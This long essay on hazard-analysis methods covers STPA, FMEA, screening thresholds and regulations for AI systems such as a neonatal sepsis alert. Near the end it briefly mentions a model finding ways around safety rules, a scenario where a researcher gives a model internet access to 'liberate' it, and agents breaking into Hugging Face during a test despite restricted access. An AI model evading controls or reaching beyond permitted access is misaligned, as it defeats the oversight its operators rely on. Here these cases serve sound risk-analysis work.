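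A case from Google Maps is more convincing because the analysis took place while the system was still a design document. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes the system, which was meant to show road closures. Outside organisations would send it lists of closed roads, and it would compare each new list with the previous one and pass only the differences on to the map.

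Suppose that 25th Street appears on a list of closed streets for the first time, and the attempt to add the closure to the map fails. Because the street is also on the next list, the system detects no change and never repeats the attempt. Drivers would keep getting directions down a closed road, even though every component had done what its designers intended. The engineers found this flaw with STPA and wrote a new design.

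Klein and colleagues estimate that this work took 26 engineer-hours, compared with on the order of months if Google had found the problem in production. They call the comparison a "coarse characterization", and the larger figure is a guess about an incident that never happened. A careful reviewer might also have spotted the flaw without STPA. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) credits the method with catching critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed. Testing that claim properly would require giving the same design document to a second team that used only Google's usual reviews.

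Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could cause minor to serious problems. Engineers fixed many of them before anything went wrong, so nobody can count how many would have become outages. Google could estimate this roughly by comparing outage rates in services that had an STPA with rates in similar services that did not.

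### Hours and expertise

The effort STPA takes varies greatly with the system. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selected training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 person-hours in total. The table compares this with the other figures.

| What the analysts examined | Method | Effort |
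|---|---|---|
| The Stuttgart students' systems | Fault tree | About 10 person-hours |
| The same systems | FMEA | About 11 person-hours |
| The same systems | STPA | About 14 person-hours |
| A text-to-image generator, for each of three analyses | STPA | 10–12 hours, plus interviews and a workshop |
| Road closures on Google Maps | STPA | 26 hours |
| A generative-AI training programme | STPA | About 50 hours |
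| Some of Google's most complex systems | STPA | Weeks of an engineer's time |

The figures for the students count all seven members of a group. None of the figures includes training.

All of these analyses take far longer than the half-hour questionnaire in New South Wales. But the state's older assessment took more than 40 hours, which is longer than the road closure analysis. A long form can therefore take as much time as a formal hazard analysis without providing a procedure for finding causes. An agency that already spends a week on paperwork for each important system could find the time for an STPA if it had someone who knew how to do one.

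Finding that person is the harder part. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google technical writer Holthaus reports that learning the theory takes significant effort, and that beginners then need guidance from someone experienced. Google trained a first class of 40 people in 2021. It later ran a two-day workshop on drawing control diagrams, where seven participants each brought a different system. The instructors struggled to teach how much detail a diagram should have, and to learn enough about each system to give useful advice.

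Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Registration filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came, and most of them never tried STPA on their own systems. If a company with Google's resources has this much trouble, a hospital shouldn't expect a short course to turn its staff into analysts. It would do better to hire or borrow one expert and have the clinicians supply the knowledge of the ward.

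An expert can sometimes get results before finishing the analysis. Holthaus describes a four-box diagram that immediately showed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, while engineers' usual data-flow diagrams can have dozens.

Frequent software updates further increase the time spent on analysis. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on risk methods for automated factories, where an update can significantly change how a whole production line behaves. They argue that engineers should redo the risk analysis before every update. Repeating a 26-hour analysis every month would take 312 hours a year, so the researchers want tools that generate and revise risk models automatically.

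### Whether two analysts would agree

If competent analysts can reach different results with the same method, an organisation can't tell how much of a result comes from the system and how much from the analyst. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the mammography study shows how much results vary between analysts. In the Stuttgart experiment, only one group applied each method to each system, and the mammography researchers worked as one team and produced a single set of ratings.

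Holthaus's trouble teaching the right level of detail for STPA suggests that two beginners would draw different diagrams of the same system. They would then examine different control actions, because the analyst takes every control action from the diagram. FMEA scores can also differ widely, as the experts' and the language models' scores for the radiotherapy planner did.

Agreement on risk tiers needs a careful measure, because two people who rate nearly everything low will agree most of the time whatever they think of the dangerous cases. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

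$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that two officers screen the same 100 AI systems, that each rates 10 of them high and 90 low, and that they agree on 86. Chance would produce agreement on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.22$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two officers agree on only three of the ten systems that each of them rated high. An agency that reported "86% agreement" would be hiding the fact that its choice of officer largely decides which systems get more scrutiny.

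For lists of hazards, the overlap between two analysts also gives a clue to how many hazards both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds $n_1$ hazards, a second team finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two teams analyse the sepsis alert separately and find 30 and 24 hazards. If 18 are the same, the estimated total is 40, and the teams have found 36 of them. If only six are the same, the estimate is 120, and they have found 48. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both teams will find the obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. Even so, a hospital that paid for two small analyses could roughly estimate how many hazards both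 had missed, which it couldn't do with one large analysis.

### Language models as hazard analysts

With language models, a second analysis could take much less work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues that they could take over repetitive parts of the work, saving engineers some effort and making the results more consistent. STPA is repetitive because the same questions come up for every control action.

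In the radiotherapy study, the experts rejected 23% of the models' suggested failure modes as meaningless or irrelevant. That rate is tolerable for brainstorming, because an expert can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds, but it would be a serious problem if a hospital put the list into its safety documents without review.

The new failure modes in that study show that the models could add to the work of human analysts, but not how much the models would miss if they worked alone. To measure that, researchers could give a model the description of a system that experts have already analysed, withhold the experts' list of hazards, and count how many of those hazards the model finds. Experts would also need to review the model's other entries, since each could be either made up or a real hazard that people had overlooked.

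Checking takes up some of the time that the models save, so it is appealing to have them check their own work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is about hazard analysis in which a language model validates its own results. A self-check can catch mistakes of form, such as an unsafe control action that isn't linked to any hazard. It is much less likely to catch a nurse missing from a diagram of the sepsis alert if the model's input didn't mention that nurses can mute the alarm, because the model would lack the same information when checking the analysis as when writing it.

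### Counting hazards and preventing harm

Most of these comparisons count the items a method produces without weighting them by importance. In the mammography study, one revised requirement is that session logs must record the times of faults and interruptions. Another is that the X-ray must stay off until the patient's posture is stable, which would matter far more to a patient. A method that produced many requirements like the first would score higher than a method that produced only the second.

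None of these studies compares a screening questionnaire with a formal analysis of the same AI system. Comparing them by counting hazards would also be pointless, because the formal analysis would automatically list more. The Australian tool would give the sepsis alert one overall rating, while the STPA of the alert listed 33 unsafe control actions. That difference does not show whether the longer list leads to fewer missed infections, which is what the hospital needs to know.

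Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which of a group of similar AI systems get a formal analysis as well as screening, then recording what goes wrong. The trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If 2% of the systems that were only screened caused a serious incident each year, and formal analysis halved that rate, a year-long trial with 500 systems in each group would be expected to produce ten incidents with screening alone and five with formal analysis added. That difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would get an answer sooner by counting more common events that often come before harm, such as alarms that nobody receives.

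## Using screening to decide when formal analysis is needed

Nobody has measured how much harm a formal hazard analysis prevents, but organisations still have to choose which AI systems get one. They can use screening to make that choice, as doctors use a cheap blood test to decide who needs a closer examination. Screening will sometimes clear a hazardous system and sometimes refer a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

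### How many hazardous systems a screen misses

Suppose a government department has 1,000 uses of AI, and 50 are hazardous, meaning they have a serious problem someone should fix. Its questionnaire flags 80% of the hazardous uses and clears 90% of the rest.

| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not hazardous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

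About 70% of the referrals are false alarms because harmless systems are much more common than hazardous ones. The screen is still very useful because, without it, the department would have to analyse about 800 randomly chosen systems to find 40 hazardous ones.

A cleared system has a 1.2% chance of being hazardous (10 out of 865), compared with 5% before screening. That figure depends on how many of the systems are hazardous to begin with, as well as on the questionnaire. In a hospital where 300 of 1,000 systems were hazardous, the same questionnaire would clear 690 systems, and 60 of them, or 8.7%, would be hazardous, so a low rating gives less assurance of safety there than in the department.

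A real department wouldn't know that it had missed ten hazardous systems. To check for misses, it would have to analyse some of the systems it had cleared. A random sample of 100 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the ten. Even if the analysts found none, the 865 cleared systems could still include more than 20 hazardous ones. A small sample can therefore reveal a bad screen more easily than it can confirm that a screen is good.

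### Where to set the threshold

If the department uses a points-based questionnaire, it can catch more hazardous systems by lowering the score at which it refers a system for formal analysis. The table shows three invented thresholds applied to the same 1,000 systems.

| Score needed for referral | Hazardous systems caught | Other systems cleared | Systems referred | Hazardous systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
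| High | 50% | 98% | 44 | 25 |
| Medium | 80% | 90% | 135 | 10 |
| Low | 96% | 60% | 428 | 2 |

The best choice depends on what a formal analysis costs and what a missed hazard costs. Suppose an analysis costs $5,000 and always finds the problem. The total cost of analyses and missed hazards is then:

| Cost of one missed hazard | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | **$0.72 million** | $0.88 million | $2.18 million |
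| $100,000 | $2.72 million | **$1.68 million** | $2.34 million |
| $1 million | $25.2 million | $10.7 million | **$4.1 million** |

A lower threshold also makes more sense when analysis is cheaper. If the cost of analysis fell to $2,500 and a missed hazard cost $100,000, the low threshold would become the cheapest, at $1.27 million compared with $1.34 million for the medium threshold.

For a single system, let $p$ be the probability that it is hazardous given its answers, $d$ the chance that the analysis finds the problem, $A$ the cost of the analysis and $M$ the cost of a missed hazard. Referral is worthwhile when

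$$p\times d\times M>A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{A}{d\,M}$$

With $A=\$5{,}000$, $M=\$100{,}000$ and an analysis that finds every problem, the department should refer any system with more than a 5% chance of being hazardous. If the analysis finds only 70% of problems, the threshold rises to about 7%, because each referral is less likely to catch a problem.

Hospitals can compare thresholds without putting a price on an infant's death, which few would do. Moving from the medium to the low threshold adds 293 analyses and catches eight more hazardous systems, or about 37 analyses per additional system caught. At 40 hours per analysis, that is most of a working year for one person. Managers can use this figure to choose a threshold. If they keep the medium one, they are in effect deciding that catching one more system like the sepsis alert isn't worth that much work.

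### What should trigger a referral

A low total score can hide a single serious answer, such as one showing that an infant could die. An organisation can avoid this by listing features that require referral for formal analysis whatever the score. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods from other industries, describes checklists with rules of this type, such as "if Z, then consult with management".

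Irreversible harm is the clearest case for automatic referral to formal analysis. If screening wrongly clears a system that then delays someone's benefit payment, the agency can discover the mistake and pay the money. It can't reverse a death, and it may be unable to recover leaked health records.

A system that acts without human review also needs a closer look, because nobody can catch an error before it takes effect. But having a reviewer shouldn't be enough to cancel the referral. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, point out that when people and automation share control, the system has the hazards of both, plus new ones from their interaction. They don't conclude that shared control is more dangerous overall, since each can compensate for the other's mistakes. The screening form could therefore include a question about whether the reviewer has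 the time, the information and the permission to overrule the system, since some reviewers, such as a doctor who must follow the sepsis alert, lack that permission.

Systems with many interacting parts, such as Google's road closure system, are hard to assess with a screening form because the person filling it in usually knows only some of the parts.

Use in a new setting is a reason to refer a system for formal analysis because past experience may no longer apply. IEC 31010, a guide to risk assessment techniques published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, ties the depth of an assessment to the situation's complexity, its novelty and how much people know about it. Established rules are usually enough if nothing is new and people understand the risk well. Those conditions would hold for a sepsis alert that has worked for years on one ward, but not when a hospital with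 different monitors and sicker infants first uses it.

These triggers can require fewer extra analyses per hazardous system found than a lower threshold does, if the missed systems share such features. Suppose the triggers catch six of the ten hazardous systems that the medium threshold missed, and also refer 60 harmless ones. That is 66 extra analyses, or 11 per hazardous system found, compared with 37 for lowering the threshold. If almost every system had one of the features, however, the triggers would refer nearly everything and the screen would save almost no time.

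Carmakers can screen individual functions as well as whole systems. VDA describes a "criticality and prioritization analysis", in which engineers rate a software function for safety, cybersecurity and whether the car can still operate if the function fails, among other things. In its example, traffic sign recognition is rated highly critical, partly because a misread sign could cause speeding. The ratings then guide fuller analyses such as FMEA. A hospital whose software has many functions could use the same approach to analyse the sepsis alarm in depth and skip the page that prints shift rotas.

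### When to screen a cleared system again

Screening results go out of date as systems are updated or put to new uses. If 3% of the 855 harmless systems that passed the screen became hazardous within a year, that would add about 26 hazardous systems, more than twice as many as the screen originally missed. An organisation that improved its questionnaire but never repeated it would not find these newly hazardous systems.

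Koessler and Schuett recommend assessing risks at regular intervals, whenever circumstances change, and before specific decisions. For a cleared system, the changes that should prompt a new screening include:

- a new purpose, group of users or type of patient;
- retraining, a new model from the supplier, or a different alarm threshold;
- access to new data or tools, or permission to act without approval;
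- an incident, a near miss or a run of complaints;
- a change in how people use the system, such as doctors no longer overruling it.

The last two require someone to watch the system in use. Yu and colleagues separate design-stage work from a further round during operation, which looks for hazards the designers missed. A hospital could set measurable triggers in advance. For the sepsis alert, these might be more than three alarms a day for a week, or a month in which doctors overruled no alarms.

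Repeating the questionnaire is better at finding new problems than mistakes in the original screening. If the ten missed systems passed because the form had no question about their danger, they will probably pass again. Evidence from use includes information the form did not collect, so after a near miss the assessor should talk to the people involved as well as repeat the questionnaire.

### Matching the method to the question

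Once a system has been referred, the best method depends on the question the analyst needs to answer. The table shows how this applies to the sepsis alert.

| Question | Suitable method | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong between the alert, the staff and the laboratory? | STPA | From the first sketch of who controls what |
| How could each function depart from what the hospital intended? | HAZOP | Once the functions are clear |
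| How could each part fail? | FMEA | Once there is a detailed design |
| What combinations of causes could leave an infant untreated? | Fault tree | After the team has identified that event |
| What could happen after an alert fails to arrive? | Event tree | When the order of the safeguards is known |
| Is the chance of an untreated infection below 1%? | Probabilistic model | When there are records or credible expert estimates |

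The order matters because the later methods depend on the earlier ones. A hospital that begins with a probabilistic model may carefully calculate the risk of a missed infection but leave out the possibility that a nurse mutes the alarm.

Tracing one serious event can show engineers which failure needs the most attention. An event tree in VDA's guide does this for a wireless software update to a car's brake controller, using illustrative probabilities. The download fails most often, 1% of the time, but the car then safely keeps its old software. The final restart fails in only 0.1% of the cases that get that far, but it can leave the driver with a failed brake controller. The engineers should therefore focus on the restart, although they would have chosen the download if they had only counted failures.

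IEC 31010 groups its techniques by purpose. FMEA and HAZOP are among those for identifying risks, bow-tie diagrams are for analysing controls, and fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks are for understanding consequences and likelihood. It puts the risk matrix under recording and reporting, which fits the evidence that matrices are a poor way to reach a judgement, though a reasonable way to display one. The list omits STPA, which is a serious gap for anyone choosing a method for software but not a reason to think the standard rejects it. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the first edition stated that leaving a technique out did not make it invalid. That edition also gave no criteria for deciding when an organisation needs a risk analysis, so a screening threshold has to come from another source.

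Koessler and Schuett make firmer recommendations, aimed at companies trying to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They reviewed ten techniques for assessing catastrophic risks. They "strongly recommend" lists of risk types, the Delphi technique and risk matrices, "recommend" bow-ties, and only "encourage" STPA, because it takes so long to learn and apply. They suggest companies start with a bow-tie and use STPA for the complex issues it raises. For the sepsis alert, a bow-tie analysis lasting an afternoon would show how much depends on clinicians noticing an infection without the alert. The hospital could then limit its STPA to the ways that safeguard might weaken.

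That sequence is sensible when time is short, but a bow-tie starts from an event the team has already named, so a danger nobody has named will not reach the STPA. A company could reduce this problem by sketching the control structure first, which takes far less time than a complete STPA.

Their strong support for risk matrices is harder to accept because matrices can rank rare catastrophes very badly. They acknowledge several of the weaknesses and propose replacing likelihood with vulnerability when likelihood is too uncertain. Vulnerability is judged mainly by how good the existing controls are, which analysts can assess with a bow-tie or an STPA. This resembles Leveson's ranking by strength of control and has the same limitation, since a weakly controlled danger may hardly ever arise.

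Koessler and Schuett excluded methods designed for hardware reliability and considered fault trees and event trees too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks. They chose methods by reasoning about what each can do, without testing any on an AI system. Their selection also suits catastrophic AI risks better than it would suit a hospital, where equipment fails and a fault tree is often useful.

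The stage of development also affects the choice. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that AI companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% that they should do so before training. Before training, there is no model to test, but a company can use STPA to examine how it would keep control of the model. In one of their scenarios, a researcher becomes secretly convinced that the model is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it. A capability test would not reveal this weakness because it lies in the company's rules about who can grant access.

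IEC 31010, like Koessler and Schuett, favours using several techniques rather than one for unfamiliar problems. It also says that conventional techniques might not be useful for very novel issues where there is little experience, and that even several of them together may give only a partial understanding. Its techniques, it says, work best for moderately complex situations with some information available. The sepsis alert fits that description much better than a general-purpose model.

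### What the rules require

Laws on AI mostly require organisations to assess risks without telling them how. The European Commission's *Article 9* page contains the risk management duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, which will apply to the sepsis alert from August 2028 if a company sells it as a medical device. The provider must:

- identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
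- estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on the market;
- adopt measures that leave an acceptable residual risk, both for each hazard and overall.

Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process with regular reviews. It also requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which clearly applies to a device for newborns. It does not specify a method of analysis, so a provider could use STPA, FMEA or a well-documented matrix, as long as the analysis covered the required steps.

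The "probabilistic thresholds" in the article are for testing the system's performance. A developer could set a target of detecting 80% of infections and meet it without estimating how many infants would die. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital orders its doctors to obey every alarm, the provider may be able to do little more than warn against it, so the hospital needs its own analysis.

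The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models goes further for the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, companies that sign it agree to carry out both risk modelling, which works out how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. They also report that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, leaves the methods of assessment largely undefined. A company could therefore say it had assessed the risk whether it relied on capability tests or built a full probabilistic model.

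The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 is much more specific. It sorts safety-related functions into levels from A to D, with D the strictest. According to VDA, engineers start with an FMEA of the system. At the higher levels, the standard also requires a fault tree and a separate safety analysis of the software, and VDA's procedure ends with a check that safeguards assumed to be independent are in fact independent. For functions unrelated to safety, engineers can choose their own method.

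| Rule | What it asks for | Does it name a method? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Identification, estimation, evaluation and treatment of risks | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk modelling and estimation, using the "state of the art" | It names the type of work but no technique |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of risks from frontier AI | Largely leaves it open |
| ISO 26262 | Safety analysis that becomes stricter at higher levels | Yes, including fault trees at higher levels |

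ISO 26262 thus ties each screening result to a fixed follow-up. An engineer who finds that a function is at level D knows what to do next, while a provider whose system is "high-risk" under the AI Act still has to choose how to analyze it. Medical device makers have their own risk management standard, ISO 14971, and Article 9 of the Act lets companies combine its duties with risk procedures they already follow under other EU laws, so the maker of the sepsis alert won't need two separate processes.

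A good reason for the law to leave the method open is that AI changes quickly. A law that had prescribed FMEA in 2020 would have pushed developers of general-purpose models towards very long lists of bad answers. Prescribing a method is difficult even in ISO 26262. VDA considers fault trees only partly suitable for analysing software-based functions, which helps explain why the standard also calls for a software analysis.

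If companies choose their own method, a company under pressure can pick the one least likely to find hazards, and a regulator can't easily compare two companies that used different methods. A rule could avoid both problems by specifying what an analysis must contain instead of naming a method. For example, it could require a diagram of who controls the system, the causes found for each serious hazard, and evidence that the safeguards don't share a weakness. Companies could then use any method that produced these results.

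### Fixed requirements and estimates in five industries

Older industries have had to decide when an estimate of risk is enough and when a system must meet a fixed requirement. Touzet and colleagues compared five of these industries and found that all combine fixed requirements with probabilistic estimates. A fixed requirement specifies a difficult situation that the system must withstand, however unlikely it is, and the system either passes or fails. The estimates cover the wider range of things that could go wrong.

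| Industry | Fixed part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must protect the core after a major coolant leak, even if the worst single safety-system failure happens too | Chances of core damage and a radioactive release, and the effects on the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Likelihood and severity ratings for other hazards |
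| Finance | Banks must undergo stress tests against events such as a severe recession | Estimates of how much a bank could lose, and how often |
| Submarines | Verified evidence must show that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Estimates for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, and searches for unsafe interactions | Expected yearly losses in money |

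Organisations differ widely in how much they rely on probabilistic estimates. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept them for certification because nobody can verify them. Banks rely mostly on such estimates and use stress tests as a backup.

Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well, because a severity score ignores likelihood but doesn't guarantee that a system will survive an attack. The comparison is therefore good evidence that established industries use both kinds of analysis, but weaker evidence that they all guarantee safety against their worst events. It also can't show how much of their safety comes from combining the two.

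Touzet and colleagues also want AI regulation to combine the two, and argue that the probability of some harms must be zero. No fixed requirement achieves that. For example, an aircraft required to climb after losing one engine can still crash after losing both. But the requirement stops a manufacturer from arguing that engine failure is too rare to design for, and preventing that kind of argument would be valuable for AI too.

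Touzet and colleagues see an obstacle in that nobody can yet give such guarantees for advanced AI. Nuclear engineers can list a limited set of serious accidents and use physics to show that the reactor would withstand them. Developers of general-purpose models can't produce a stable list, because the models have so many uses and can gain unexpected abilities. A model may also find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to see what happens. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI and into ways to understand how current models reach their decisions.

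For narrower systems, engineers don't have to wait for that research, because they can put the fixed requirement on something simpler than the model. An insulin pump could have a separate circuit that caps the hourly dose, whatever the algorithm outputs. Engineers could test that circuit thoroughly and use estimates for the smaller dosing errors it allows. Developers can try something similar with a general-purpose model by cutting off its network access, although OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face during a test. Once such a model is answering millions of people, there is no equivalent of a maximum dose, because the same code can repair one company's network and help someone attack another's.
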